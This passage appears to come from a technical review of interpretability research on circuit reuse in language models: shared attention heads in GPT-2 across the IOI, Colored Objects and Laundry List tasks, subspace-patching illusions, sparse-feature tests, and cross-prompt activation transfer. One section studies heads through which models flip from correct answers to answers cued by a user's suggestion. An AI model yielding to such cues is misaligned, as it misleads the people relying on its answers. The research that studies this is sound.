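Merullo and colleagues also blocked the object word and looked at what the mover heads did. When the right colour was first or third in the list, the movers attended less to it and more to the wrong colours, as expected from the role. This didn't happen when the right colour was in the middle, which may be partly because the model is generally sensitive to the order of the colours.

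Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested published groups of heads by swapping weights between heads. If two heads do the same job, the swap should leave the model's predictions largely unchanged. They swapped the matrices that control attention separately from those that control output, for every pair of heads in a circuit. They then gave the published groups a silhouette score, which is positive when heads are more interchangeable with members of their own group than with those of the nearest other group.

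The Colored Objects groups scored 0.02, the lowest of the five circuits tested, while random groups of the same heads scored −0.28. The IOI groups in GPT-2 Small scored 0.21. The Colored Objects groups did better than chance, but their members are hardly more interchangeable with each other than with other heads. Swapping weights is a demanding test, though, because two heads could both copy tokens and still fail it if they read from different parts of the residual stream.

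### Inhibition heads without a target

Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects, although a list of important heads would suggest that the model doesn't use them. At the colon, the heads attend to the three colours in the question and to the answer of the solved example. These are all sensible targets for an inhibition signal, but the heads don't favour the wrong colours. Head 12.3 also writes against whichever colour it attends to, as it does with names in IOI.

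This spread makes the signal nearly useless. A mover head turns its attention scores into weights with a softmax, so lowering the scores of all three colours by the same amount leaves the ratios between their weights unchanged and gives the right colour no advantage. The inhibition heads even do slight harm. Replacing their contribution to the movers' queries with one from the counterfactual prompt improved the logit difference by about 1% to 3%, whereas replacing a useful signal should reduce it.

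In IOI, where the inhibition heads attend depends on repetition. In the coloured-objects task, none of the three colours repeats within the question, yet the heads still attend to them. The description "attends to candidate answers that earlier heads have marked" is therefore partly wrong for this task. The heads attend to the candidates without such a mark, but they lack information about which candidates to suppress.

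Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about the object in the question may not be complete in time for the inhibition heads to use it. The content gatherers, which bring in this information, are in layers 11 to 13, while the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. A deeper model might have similar inhibition heads in later layers, where they could use the information.

The negative mover also keeps a weak version of its IOI behaviour, although it contributes only about 1% of the logit difference. It gives almost all of its attention to the first token, and the rest goes mostly to the colours and the solved example's answer. Suppressing that answer could stop the model from repeating it.

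### Repairing the circuit

If the inhibition heads lack only a target, supplying one should activate the rest of the IOI mechanism. At the colon, Merullo and colleagues made the three inhibition heads and the negative mover attend to the two wrong colours. In the example about the mug, each head would split its attention 50/50 between "black" and "yellow". They left the heads' weights unchanged and let everything downstream compute as usual.

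| Heads forced onto the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new errors, but the accuracy gain alone proves little. The hard part of Colored Objects is telling the right colour from the two wrong ones, and here the experimenters did that for the model. Any head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to would improve the answers if it were made to attend to the wrong colours. That is probably enough to explain the 78.1% for the negative mover. The result confirms that head 19.1 can suppress colours as well as names, but it isn't evidence about a whole circuit.

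The behaviour of the mover heads is more informative, because Merullo and colleagues did not intervene on them. If the IOI account is right, the movers should attend less to the tokens the inhibition heads target and contribute more to the right answer. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled, and heads 16.15 and 19.15 made especially large gains.

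Merullo and colleagues also found that, among all the heads they had not forced, those with the largest direct effect on the logits before the intervention tended to increase their contribution most after it (Spearman correlation 0.69). This indicates that the improvement came from the heads that copy the answer, as the hypothesis requires.

The order of the layers helps to separate the effects of the two halves of the intervention. The main movers are in layers 15 to 19. The negative mover is in layer 19, too late to affect where they attend, so any change in their attention must come from the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. Inhibition head 12.3 also lowers the logits of the wrong colours directly, but Merullo and colleagues found this direct effect too small to explain the gain in accuracy.

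The argument still has gaps. The movers' attention was measured on prompts that the model already got right, which allows a fair comparison before and after the intervention, but the accuracy gain came from the other prompts. A useful control would be to force random heads from layers 12 and 13 to attend to the wrong colours, since a strong signal about those colours from any head might disturb the movers' queries. The averages could also hide movers that don't respond. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for reproducing interpretability experiments, patched the inhibition heads into each of GPT-2 Small's three main movers separately on the IOI task. The logit difference fell by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts for two of the movers, but rose by 4.9% for the third.

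Even with these gaps, the repair is good evidence that the link from inhibition heads to mover heads works on colours, but it doesn't show that the model uses this link without intervention. Forcing the attention pattern skips the first part of the role, what the head reads, which is the part that fails in Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues call the inhibition and mover heads a modular subcircuit that the model can use across domains, which doesn't mean that it uses them in every domain. In normal operation, GPT-2 Medium chooses among the colours mostly with the content gatherers and gets about half of the answers wrong.

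### Contrast tasks and the choice of the pair

The 78% overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits would mean little if any two circuits in GPT-2 Medium overlapped as much, so Merullo and colleagues traced two more for comparison, using about 200 examples for each. The Greater-Than circuit has 18 components, half of them MLP layers. It shares three induction heads with the IOI circuit (17%), and the same three plus one mover head with the Colored Objects circuit (22%). In the World Capitals circuit, which completes sentences such as "The capital of France is", 4 of the 16 components (25%) appear in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits.

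These percentages are not directly comparable with the 78%, because they include MLPs and divide by the size of only one circuit. If we count only heads and divide by the number of distinct heads across both circuits, the published lists give roughly 9% and 12% for Greater-Than and 13% for World Capitals. The contrast with 78% is still large, though it depends somewhat on where the study draws the boundary of a circuit. For example, the study counts head 14.14 as shared by Greater-Than and Colored Objects but not by IOI, although one appendix lists it among the IOI movers with the largest effects.

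The few shared heads in Greater-Than seem to do their usual jobs. Induction heads such as 7.2 and 9.9 attend from the final "17" to the digits that followed the earlier "17", and their scores on random sequences also support this reading. It is mainly the MLP layers that then compare the years, and these layers play almost no part in the other two circuits.

In the World Capitals task, seven heads write the capital to the logits, and four of them (16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12) are mover heads in both IOI and Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues patched these heads' queries, keys and values and found that the values at the country's position mattered most. Those values depend on early MLP layers, which apparently add information about the capital to the representation of the country. The heads then attend to "France", for example, and promote "Paris".

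These heads have changed their role if a mover head is defined as one that promotes the token it attends to. If it is instead defined as one that moves a candidate answer from the attended position to the output, their role is the same, and the early MLP layers have changed the information at that position. The second definition covers all three tasks and is consistent with the heads' output matrices being fixed. It is also easier to satisfy, so anyone testing it should specify beforehand what information the attended position will contain.

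When Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects, they already knew the task from earlier work and had noticed that it seemed to require the same strategy as IOI, selecting one answer from a list of distractors. This is a sensible way to find a case of reuse, but not to measure how often reuse occurs. They acknowledge that they could not confirm that the circuit generalizes beyond the tasks they studied, and that the same components might behave differently in conditions they did not foresee. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Large and XL, they also found fewer of the same heads at the top of both lists, although many had similar functions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reasonably concludes from this study and the one on IOI variants that reuse can occur, but that researchers shouldn't presume either reuse or its failure in a new setting.

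### Heads shared by several biases

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, asked a similar question about newer models. Their tests of shared heads used models with up to 14 billion parameters. They studied cues, which are additions to a multiple-choice prompt that point to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. The four main types are a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier copy of the question with a wrong answer. They call it a flip when a cue makes a model switch from a correct answer to the cued one.

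Gupta and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by replacing each head's output at the last position with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many flips this reversed, then patched the top eight together. Patching these eight reversed 69% to 92% of flips across the four cue types in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The effect was less concentrated in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the top eight reversed 44%.

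A pooled list could still combine separate heads for separate biases. To check this, they selected the heads using three cue types and patched them on the fourth:

| Cue type left out of the selection | Flips reversed, Llama-3.1-8B | Flips reversed, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
| Fake earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| Irrelevant fact | 81% | 69% |
| Wrong worked example | 93% | 69% |

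Random sets averaged 1% to 6%. This design avoids a weakness of the IOI comparison, because the held-out cue does not influence which heads the experimenters pick. The results show that the same heads transmit the effect of all four cues, not just that they matter somewhere in each task. The test does not establish what information the heads take from each cue or what they write.

Gupta and colleagues propose roles for heads, but the evidence for them is uneven. They call a head a writer if patching it reverses many flips and it usually attends most strongly to something other than the letter of the cued option. They call a head a reader if it most often attends most strongly to that letter. Only the writer label uses evidence from an intervention. They list three readers each for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and eight of these nine heads reverse almost no flips when patched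 alone. Only one of the nine, head 18.28 in Llama, is among the top eight heads that they patched together.

Attention to the cued letter is also ambiguous, since a head may attend to a letter only because the model is about to choose it. Gupta and colleagues checked this on prompts with no cue. When the model chose the letter in question, the readers attended most strongly to that letter in 22% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% when the model answered correctly.

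They tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only 1 when they froze the writers at their values from the cued prompt, which suggests that the readers act through the writers. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, but only 3 with the writers frozen. The writers evidently pass on the effects of other heads too, so the result isn't specific to the readers.

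All four cue types also share a multiple-choice format, so part of what the heads have in common could be that they handle option letters. When the cue named no letter and the model had to answer with the option's text, the patch still reversed 20% of flips in Gemma-2-2b and 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, well above random heads but far below the original figures. On open questions, the patch reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma. In Llama it reversed only 4 of 56, one more than the best random set, while patching the writers alone reversed 10.

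## Testing the signal inside a component: subspaces and sparse features

Gupta and colleagues patched the whole output of each head. That output is a vector that can vary in 64 independent directions in GPT-2 Small, so two tasks that share a head may depend on different directions. For a stricter test of functional reuse, researchers can isolate one signal within the output and check whether the same later component reads it in both tasks.

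### Communication channels between heads

Wang and colleagues used path patching to show that GPT-2 Small's inhibition heads act on the queries of the mover heads, but this did not identify which part of the inhibition heads' output has that effect. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for that part in the model's weights. They use Elhage and colleagues' term "communication channel" for the few directions through which one head influences a later one.

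Their method begins with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of very simple matrices. For a head's output-value matrix,

$$W_{OV}=\sum_{i=0}^{63} s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors of length one and $s_i$ is a strength, with the largest first. Term $i$ measures how far the attended residual stream points along $u_i$ and writes a proportional amount along $v_i$. Each term is thus a one-dimensional slice of the head. The label 8.6.2 refers to slice 2 of head 8.6, counting from zero.

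To find which slices a later head reads, they used a composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

$$CS(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the link from an inhibition head to a mover head, $W_1$ is the inhibition head's $W_{OV}$ and $W_2$ is the mover head's $W_{QK}$. The score is high if the inhibition head writes mostly in directions that the mover head's queries are sensitive to. For a single slice, the strength cancels and the score becomes $\lVert v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\rVert/\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F$. A random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream would score about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.04$.

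Scores for whole heads were too noisy, since pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Scores for single slices were much clearer. Slice 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for its head when paired with mover head 9.9, and each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant slice. Duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds the inhibition heads mainly through two slices. But Merullo and colleagues found no such outliers in the link from a previous-token head to the keys of an induction head, so not every connection between heads is concentrated in a few slices. They also cannot calculate the score cleanly for queries and keys in models that encode position by rotating these vectors, as many newer models do.

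### The inhibition channel in IOI

To measure what the channel does, they defined an inhibition score as the share of attention that head 9.9 gives to the right name minus the share it gives to the first mention of the repeated name. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to the right name, −1 if it all goes to the repeated one, and 0 if the two get equal shares. Setting the strength of the dominant slice to zero in one inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7% to 14%, but had little effect in head 7.3. These are sizeable reductions for removing one of 64 slices from one of four heads.

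The reverse test kept one slice in each inhibition head and removed the rest. The average score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when the kept slices were the ones head 9.9 reads most, and to 0.04 when they were the ones with the largest strengths. The direction a head writes in most strongly is therefore not necessarily the one that matters for its role.

A high composition score is not enough to identify a component's role either. Slice 8.3.0 has the strongest connection to head 9.9 of any slice in the earlier layers, yet removing it reduced the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to mark relevant words instead. After "I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to a suitable noun from earlier in the text, such as "book", compared with about 5% when the verb did not fit the noun. Heads 8.3 and 8.6 both write to the queries of the same mover head, but they apparently write different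 information.

Merullo and colleagues then replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of its dominant direction on 200 IOI prompts, half with the right name first and half with it second. Moving slice 8.10.1 one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was repeated. The substituted vector came from the weights and contained nothing from the prompt, so the signal must refer to a position in the list rather than a particular name. Random heads and slices outside the channel did not have this effect.

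To see whether the channel also controls the answer, they patched it between minimally different IOI prompts and used two measures. The fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD, is

$$\text{FLDD}=1-\frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{original logit difference}}$$

FLDD is 0% if the patch changes nothing, 100% if it removes the model's preference for the right name, and above 100% if it reverses that preference. Interchange accuracy is the fraction of patches after which the model prefers the other name. The channel had an average FLDD of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. On average, the patch almost erased the model's preference, but it reversed the preference in only about a third of cases.

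### The same channel in the Laundry List task

If the channel carries a position, it should also work on lists of things other than names, and on lists with more than two candidates. To test this, they built the Laundry List task. Each prompt names $N$ objects to buy, then says in what order to buy them. This second list is shuffled and leaves out one object, which the model has to supply. For example, if the first list is a pencil, a cup and a leash, and the second mentions the cup and then the pencil, the answer is "leash". They drew the objects from a set of 22 and made 250 prompts for each $N$ from 3 to 20. The shuffling and the different sentence format keep the model from solving the task just by continuing a repeated sequence.

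If the inhibition heads play their inhibition role here, they should attend to the objects that occur twice, and they do when the model predicts the last object. Changing the signal should also move head 9.9's attention from one object to another according to position. Varying the value of a single slice was not enough to do this, because head 9.9 attended mostly to the first or last object and rarely to those in between.

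They therefore varied three slices together, one from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. (One passage gives the third as 8.6.10, presumably a misprint for the 8.10.1 of the IOI tests.) They tried every combination of 21 values per slice, from −100 to 100, and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most. The settings fell into orderly, separate regions, one for each position in the list. As the lists grew longer, the regions for the middle objects shrank, and at around nine or ten objects the regions began to break up. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this limited space is one reason the model does worse on longer lists.

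Setting the three slices to the region for the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

As with the repaired attention in Colored Objects, these gains overstate how well the model uses the channel by itself, because the experimenters used the position of the correct answer to choose each setting. They also mapped the regions on Laundry List prompts, so they did not predict from the IOI results which settings would work. The directions did carry over from IOI, and they act the same way, by steering head 9.9 to a position in a list. This is good evidence that head 9.9 reads the same signal in both tasks.

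The evidence that the inhibition heads write a useful signal in the second task is weaker, since it comes mainly from where they attend. A more direct test would take two Laundry List prompts with the same objects but a different one missing, and swap only the values that the three slices naturally take in each. Head 9.9's attention and the model's answer should then switch too. Swapping three other slices of the same heads would be a suitable control.

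### The subspace illusion

A patch along a direction can produce the expected answer even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Patching along a direction $v$ of length one changes an activation $h$ to

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+\big((h'-h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

where $h'$ is the activation from the other prompt. For this to change the answer, the two activations must differ along $v$, and moving along $v$ must affect the output. But these two properties can come from different parts of $v$. One part can be disconnected, meaning that it differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The other can be dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but normally stays the same.

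For example, their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two values. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$. The patch appears to have transferred the number, but it has not changed the third value, which is the only one the network normally uses.

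Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on IOI. They looked for a signal about the position of the names using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has a desired effect on the answer. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP sits between the inhibition heads and the mover heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little.

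| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
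| Direction to which the movers' attention is most sensitive | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching along the trained direction in the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference, although patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the effect disappeared after removing the direction's disconnected part, which by definition cannot influence the output. For the direction in the residual stream, removing the part that the mover heads cannot read made much less difference. The residual-stream direction is also similar to the one to which the mover heads' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

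Researchers dispute whether the MLP result is an illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that Wu and colleagues reject the dormant-pathway interpretation, and offer a more general account of why a direction can have a larger effect than the state that contains it. The effects of perpendicular parts add up roughly to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the answer back. Training that rewards larger effects tends to select such parts. In one test on film reviews, a trained direction moved a small Qwen model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. By this reasoning, the 140.7% in the table is not evidence that the direction isolates the position signal better than the whole residual stream does.

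Merullo and colleagues address the illusion by comparing their 97.5% and 35% with the −8% and 0% from Makelov's study, but those lower figures come from patching the whole MLP. The illusory direction itself scored 46.7% and 4.2%, and a large effect does not rule out an illusion anyway. Better arguments for the inhibition channel are that its directions come from the model's weights, so no training objective has inflated their effect on the answer, and that the composition score shows head 9.9's queries are unusually sensitive to them. It would still help to repeat the patch with only the part of each direction that the movers can read, as Makelov and colleagues did.

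This answer also covers only IOI. In the Laundry List experiment, the slices took values from a fixed grid, not from another prompt. Some of these values may lie well outside what the model normally produces and could activate an otherwise dormant pathway. Exchanging values the model produces on real prompts would also reduce this risk.

### Role tests for sparse features

Sparse autoencoders provide units of a different kind, which need not belong to one head. They approximate an activation $h$ as

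$$h=b+\sum_j z_j d_j+e$$

where $b$ is a constant, $z_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active, $d_j$ is its fixed direction, and $e$ is the error that the features leave unexplained. Transcoders are related networks that use sparse features to approximate what an MLP computes from its input, so a transcoder feature can represent a step in a computation. Removing an autoencoder feature always changes $h$ along the same direction $d_j$, but what happens afterwards depends on the rest of the prompt. Two prompts can therefore activate the same feature while its later effects differ.

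To test a feature's role in a second context, a researcher can suppress it and check whether the predicted later features weaken and the answer changes. Swapping it for a related feature is a stricter test because the hypothesis then predicts a particular wrong answer, which general damage to the model is unlikely to produce. Either intervention needs to leave the error $e$ in place. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that replacing $h$ with an edited reconstruction also removes the error, so the measured effect combines both changes. Researchers need to intervene on a feature as well as measure its activity because, according to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), features that vary more closely with a behaviour do not necessarily have larger effects when changed.

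Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, carried out such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. In the sum 36 + 59, one feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and it activates features for a result that ends in 5. The same feature was active in many texts that are not written as sums, but the evidence for what it does there varies:

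| Context | Apparent addition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | Volume 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995 | Suppressing and swapping the feature |
| Table of astronomical measurements | A start at minute 6 plus about 39 minutes gives minute 45 | The feature is active |
| Table of rising costs | The previous cost plus a fixed increase | The feature is active |

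In the citation, suppressing the feature changed the predicted year. Its direct effect on the output was weak, and most of the change came through the features for the sum, as expected from its role. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the year should change from 1995 to 1998, and it did. This is strong evidence of functional reuse in that citation, because the feature has the same intermediate effect as in the written sum and the swap produces the predicted digit. However, the citation is only one prompt, and for the two tables we know only that the feature is active where addition would be useful.

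Lindsey and colleagues also examined the expression (4 + 5) * 3, which the model correctly evaluates as 27. The features for 4 + 5 appear to push the model toward the wrong answer, "9", while also supplying the 9 to features that continue the calculation. If so, the features compute the same sum as elsewhere, but later components use it differently. This evidence comes from an attribution graph, a map of influences between features in a simplified replacement for the model. They treat these graphs as hypotheses, and found them satisfactory for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One test would be to replace the features for 4 + 5 with those for 4 + 6, which should change the answer to 30 if this interpretation is right.

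*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies addition across several tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model apparently adds 6 to 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The paper identifies 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, that the model reuses in all of these tasks. Different groups of neurons compute the remainder when the sum is divided by different numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. These remainders suit ordinary addition better than counting in twelves, which supports the claim that the model uses one general mechanism.

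*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the study by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an intervention on the month task. The researchers changed the computed sum while the model worked out which month comes sixteen months after August, and the predicted month changed with it. The intervention tests whether later components use the sum to name a month, which similar neuron activity across tasks could not show. But the researchers had to increase the signal to many times its natural size, so Goodfire calls the account incomplete. As in the Laundry List task, such large values could have effects that the normal signal does not.

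Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for shared features more systematically in Gemma-2-2B. In one of their tasks, the model must copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence. In another, it must find certain trigger words and give the label that the prompt assigned to them. For each task, they selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and across nearly all prompt templates. With one type of autoencoder, they found five features for copying and nine for labelling. The Jaccard index was 0.40, which implies that the two sets share four features.

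They then removed each task's features while preserving the reconstruction error:

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Labelling | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |

Accuracy was 100% before the removal because the experiments used only prompts that the model answered correctly. The random features were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones, so the drops are specific to the selected sets. But the experiments did not test the four shared features separately, so those features could matter in only one of the tasks, or in both for different reasons. Removing just those four in each task would show whether they matter in both, and swapping their activations between prompts would help show whether they matter for the same reason.

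It is less obvious what effect to predict for a shared feature like this. Hoang and colleagues removed single features across many prompts and compared the directions in which the logits changed. If $r_i$ is the change on prompt $i$, scaled to length one, the average agreement over $n$ prompts is

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne k} r_i\cdot r_k$$

This measure is 1 if removing the feature always changes the logits in the same direction, and near 0 if the directions have little in common. Features for operations such as copying mostly had scattered effects, while features for facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects with some structure. A feature with scattered effects can still have the same role across prompts. For example, a feature that helps the model copy should promote "enlarged" in one prompt and "apple" in another, so the prediction should be about the correct word in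 each prompt. However, a feature that merely disrupts the model when removed could have equally scattered effects, and only a prediction for each individual prompt can distinguish the two.

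## Moving activations between prompts to see whether the role travels

Most of the patches described so far swap details, such as which of two names occurs twice, between prompts that require the same computation. Cross-prompt transfer is a stricter test because the experimenter tries to swap the computation itself. They take a component's activation from a source prompt that requires one computation, such as addition, and put it into a matched target prompt that requires another, such as subtraction. If the activation causes the rest of the model to add, the answer to the target prompt should change from the difference to the sum.

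In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a June preprint, Quirke (2026) applied this test to attention heads that had already passed several weaker tests. None of the heads clearly transferred a computation. Other researchers have successfully moved computations between prompts, and comparing their results with Quirke's helps clarify what a failure means.

### Four kinds of evidence

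Quirke separates four findings that researchers often treat as one:

| Evidence | What the experimenter does | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removes the component and checks whether the behaviour suffers | What information the component carries |
| Decodability | Trains a simple classifier to read the task from the component's activation | Whether the model uses that information |
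| Same-prompt repair | Removes the component, then restores its original activation in the same prompt | Whether the activation would have the same effect in another prompt |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Puts the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation | Whether the model normally relies on this signal |

The study used instruction-following versions of three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts came from five families: arithmetic, comparisons of numbers, properties such as being odd or prime, dates, and clock times. Each family had 25 prompts that called for contrasting computations, such as adding or subtracting hours. A sixth family, factual recall, served as a control.

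To choose heads, Quirke set each head's output to zero at every position and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. A head's score was the damage to the family of interest minus the largest damage to any other family:

$$s_h=\Delta_{\text{target}}(h)-\max_{f\ne\text{target}}\Delta_f(h)$$

Removing the five selected heads together caused cleanly selective damage in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and computation family. The full transfer test with matched controls covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations left after excluding factual recall, though every model and every computation family appears at least once.

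A classifier identified the prompt family from the five heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well.

### A repair without a transfer

Qwen's clock-time prompts seemed a good place to look for a signal that transfers between prompts, because removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 in any other prompt family. Restoring the activations of the leading head, L0H0 (layer 0, head 0), over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Restoring them where the model produces its answer repaired only 6%, so the head contributes while the model processes the question.

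Quirke then moved the head's activations, at all prompt positions, from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. Without a control, this would look like evidence that the head carries addition.

In the control, the source and target prompts required the same computation, so there was no other operation to transfer, yet the source answer rose even more, by 1.338. This control also reduced the share of prompts on which the right answer ranked first from 0.625 to 0.500. In further checks, other candidate answers linked to the source's operation moved with the source answer, but so did impossible or badly formatted answers. The patch evidently transferred much of the source prompt's content, but nothing specific to addition.

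This is plausible for a head in the first layer, which reads the tokens before any other component processes them. It might pass on the word "after", but restoring its output could also repair the damage just by giving later layers the wording they need.

### What each control rules out

The same-computation control tests whether a patch merely moves the content or style of the source prompt. The other three controls cover different explanations:

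- In a same-answer control, the source asks for a different computation but has the same answer as the target. A similar effect here would suggest that the patch carries something linked to the answer, or disturbs the prompt in general.
- In a same-prompt control, the target receives its own activations. The output should hardly change, and a large change would mean that the patching procedure itself disrupts the model.
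- A matched random control makes an arbitrary change of the same size. If it works equally well, then the size of the change explains the result, whatever the activation contains.

The same-answer control is the hardest to interpret because its source prompt still requires a different computation, which could itself transfer. In Mistral's comparison prompts, moving activations from the five selected heads reduced the share of right answers from 0.730 to 0.645, and the same-answer control reduced it from 0.725 to 0.600. The first drop is therefore not clear evidence of a switch in computation, but both drops could have a cause other than general disruption.

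Quirke also requires the model's preferred answer to change. One group of directions in Qwen's head L14H15 distinguishes relations such as "largest" and "smallest". Strengthening this group's signal in a later layer raised the source answer's log-probability by up to 0.222, which is about a 25% increase in its probability. But the preferred answer did not change on any of ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided, and same-answer controls produced similar shifts.

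The main evidence table contains eight cases where restoring heads at prompt positions repaired most of the damage. None passed the transfer test:

| Model and family | Heads | Same-prompt repair | Change in source answer's log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control moved more |
| Llama, number properties | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
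| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | No useful effect |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, dates | Top five | 0.98 | −0.006 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Controls moved similarly |
| Mistral, comparisons | Top five | 0.83 | +0.088 | Controls moved similarly |

A ninth entry, Qwen's arithmetic head L23H12, contributes at the answer positions, so it was not a suitable candidate for carrying the request.

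The results clearly separate same-prompt repair from transfer, but they make a weaker case against using decodability as evidence. A head can transfer a computation only if its activations differ between computations within a family. A classifier using Mistral's L25H12 told "before" from "after" with only 56% accuracy, barely better than guessing. For L8H1, accuracy was 4% on five kinds of comparison, even though a classifier could identify the prompt family well from the same head. Since these distinctions could hardly be decoded from the heads, it's not surprising that the heads failed to transfer them. Quirke also reports the heads' transfer results as single estimates, without full confidence intervals.

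### Two-step arithmetic

A model might need a separate signal for the operation only when it has to combine several steps. To check this, Quirke gave Qwen expressions of the forms $(a\pm b)\times c$ and $(a\pm b)+c$. Quirke took the average difference in the residual stream between prompts with an inner plus and prompts with an inner minus, and added this direction while the model generated its answer, rather than moving individual heads' activations.

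The operation was easy to decode from the residual stream, but the model never gave the answer that the other operation would produce, with 0 of 32 trials in each direction for the first form and 0 of 32 for the second. When $n$ trials produce no successes, the upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is $1-0.025^{1/n}$. For 32 trials this is 0.109, so the data are compatible with a success rate of up to about 11%, which is below the 30% that Quirke had set beforehand as the effect size of interest.

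With the multiplication form, the intervention clearly altered the output in one direction but had almost no effect in the other, so the two directions do not provide equally strong evidence. The experiment also lacked a positive control at the same layer to show that an intervention there could switch the operation. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed its technical checks before the intervention, so the result applies only to Qwen.

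### Function vectors

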